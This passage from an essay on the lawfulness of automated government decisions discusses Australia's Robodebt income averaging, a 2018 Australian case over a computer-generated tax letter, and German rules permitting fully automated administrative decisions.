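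But an accurate record can describe a decision that nobody had the right to make. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded money from people who had received welfare benefits, often because it had averaged their yearly income. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13. Her income averaged A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. The system would treat her as having earned that amount in each fortnight on benefits, and calculate that the state had overpaid her.

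The department could have explained this calculation perfectly, and anyone could have repeated it, but it was still unlawful because her entitlement depended on what she earned in each fortnight. Australian law allowed the department to make decisions by computer, but not to treat an average as proof of a debt, as the government conceded in court in 2019. Lazar uses the scheme to show what explanations are for. Once people knew the rule, they could see that the department had no authority to apply it. The records of the humanities grants similarly helped to show that DOGE had made decisions that belonged to the agency.

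Requiring a human decision-maker can also hurt the person affected. In 2018 an Australian court considered a computer-generated letter that appeared to let a taxpayer settle his debt, including interest, for about A$839,000. He paid, and the tax office then demanded more interest. Most of the judges sided with the tax office. They held that the letter was not a decision, and so did not bind the office, because no official had considered the matter and reached a conclusion. Legislators could prevent this by making agencies responsible for what their systems send out, even if no one read it first.

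Laws can also openly give automated systems the authority to make decisions. Since 2017, German authorities have been allowed to issue fully automated decisions if a law permits it and the decision involves no discretion. Galetta and Hofmann doubt that anyone can cleanly separate decisions that involve discretion from those that don't, because programmers interpret the law whenever they turn it into code. The office that holds the power should therefore approve that interpretation, under its own name, before the system runs. In Australia, this would have required a named official to approve income averaging as proof of a debt before the first letter went out.
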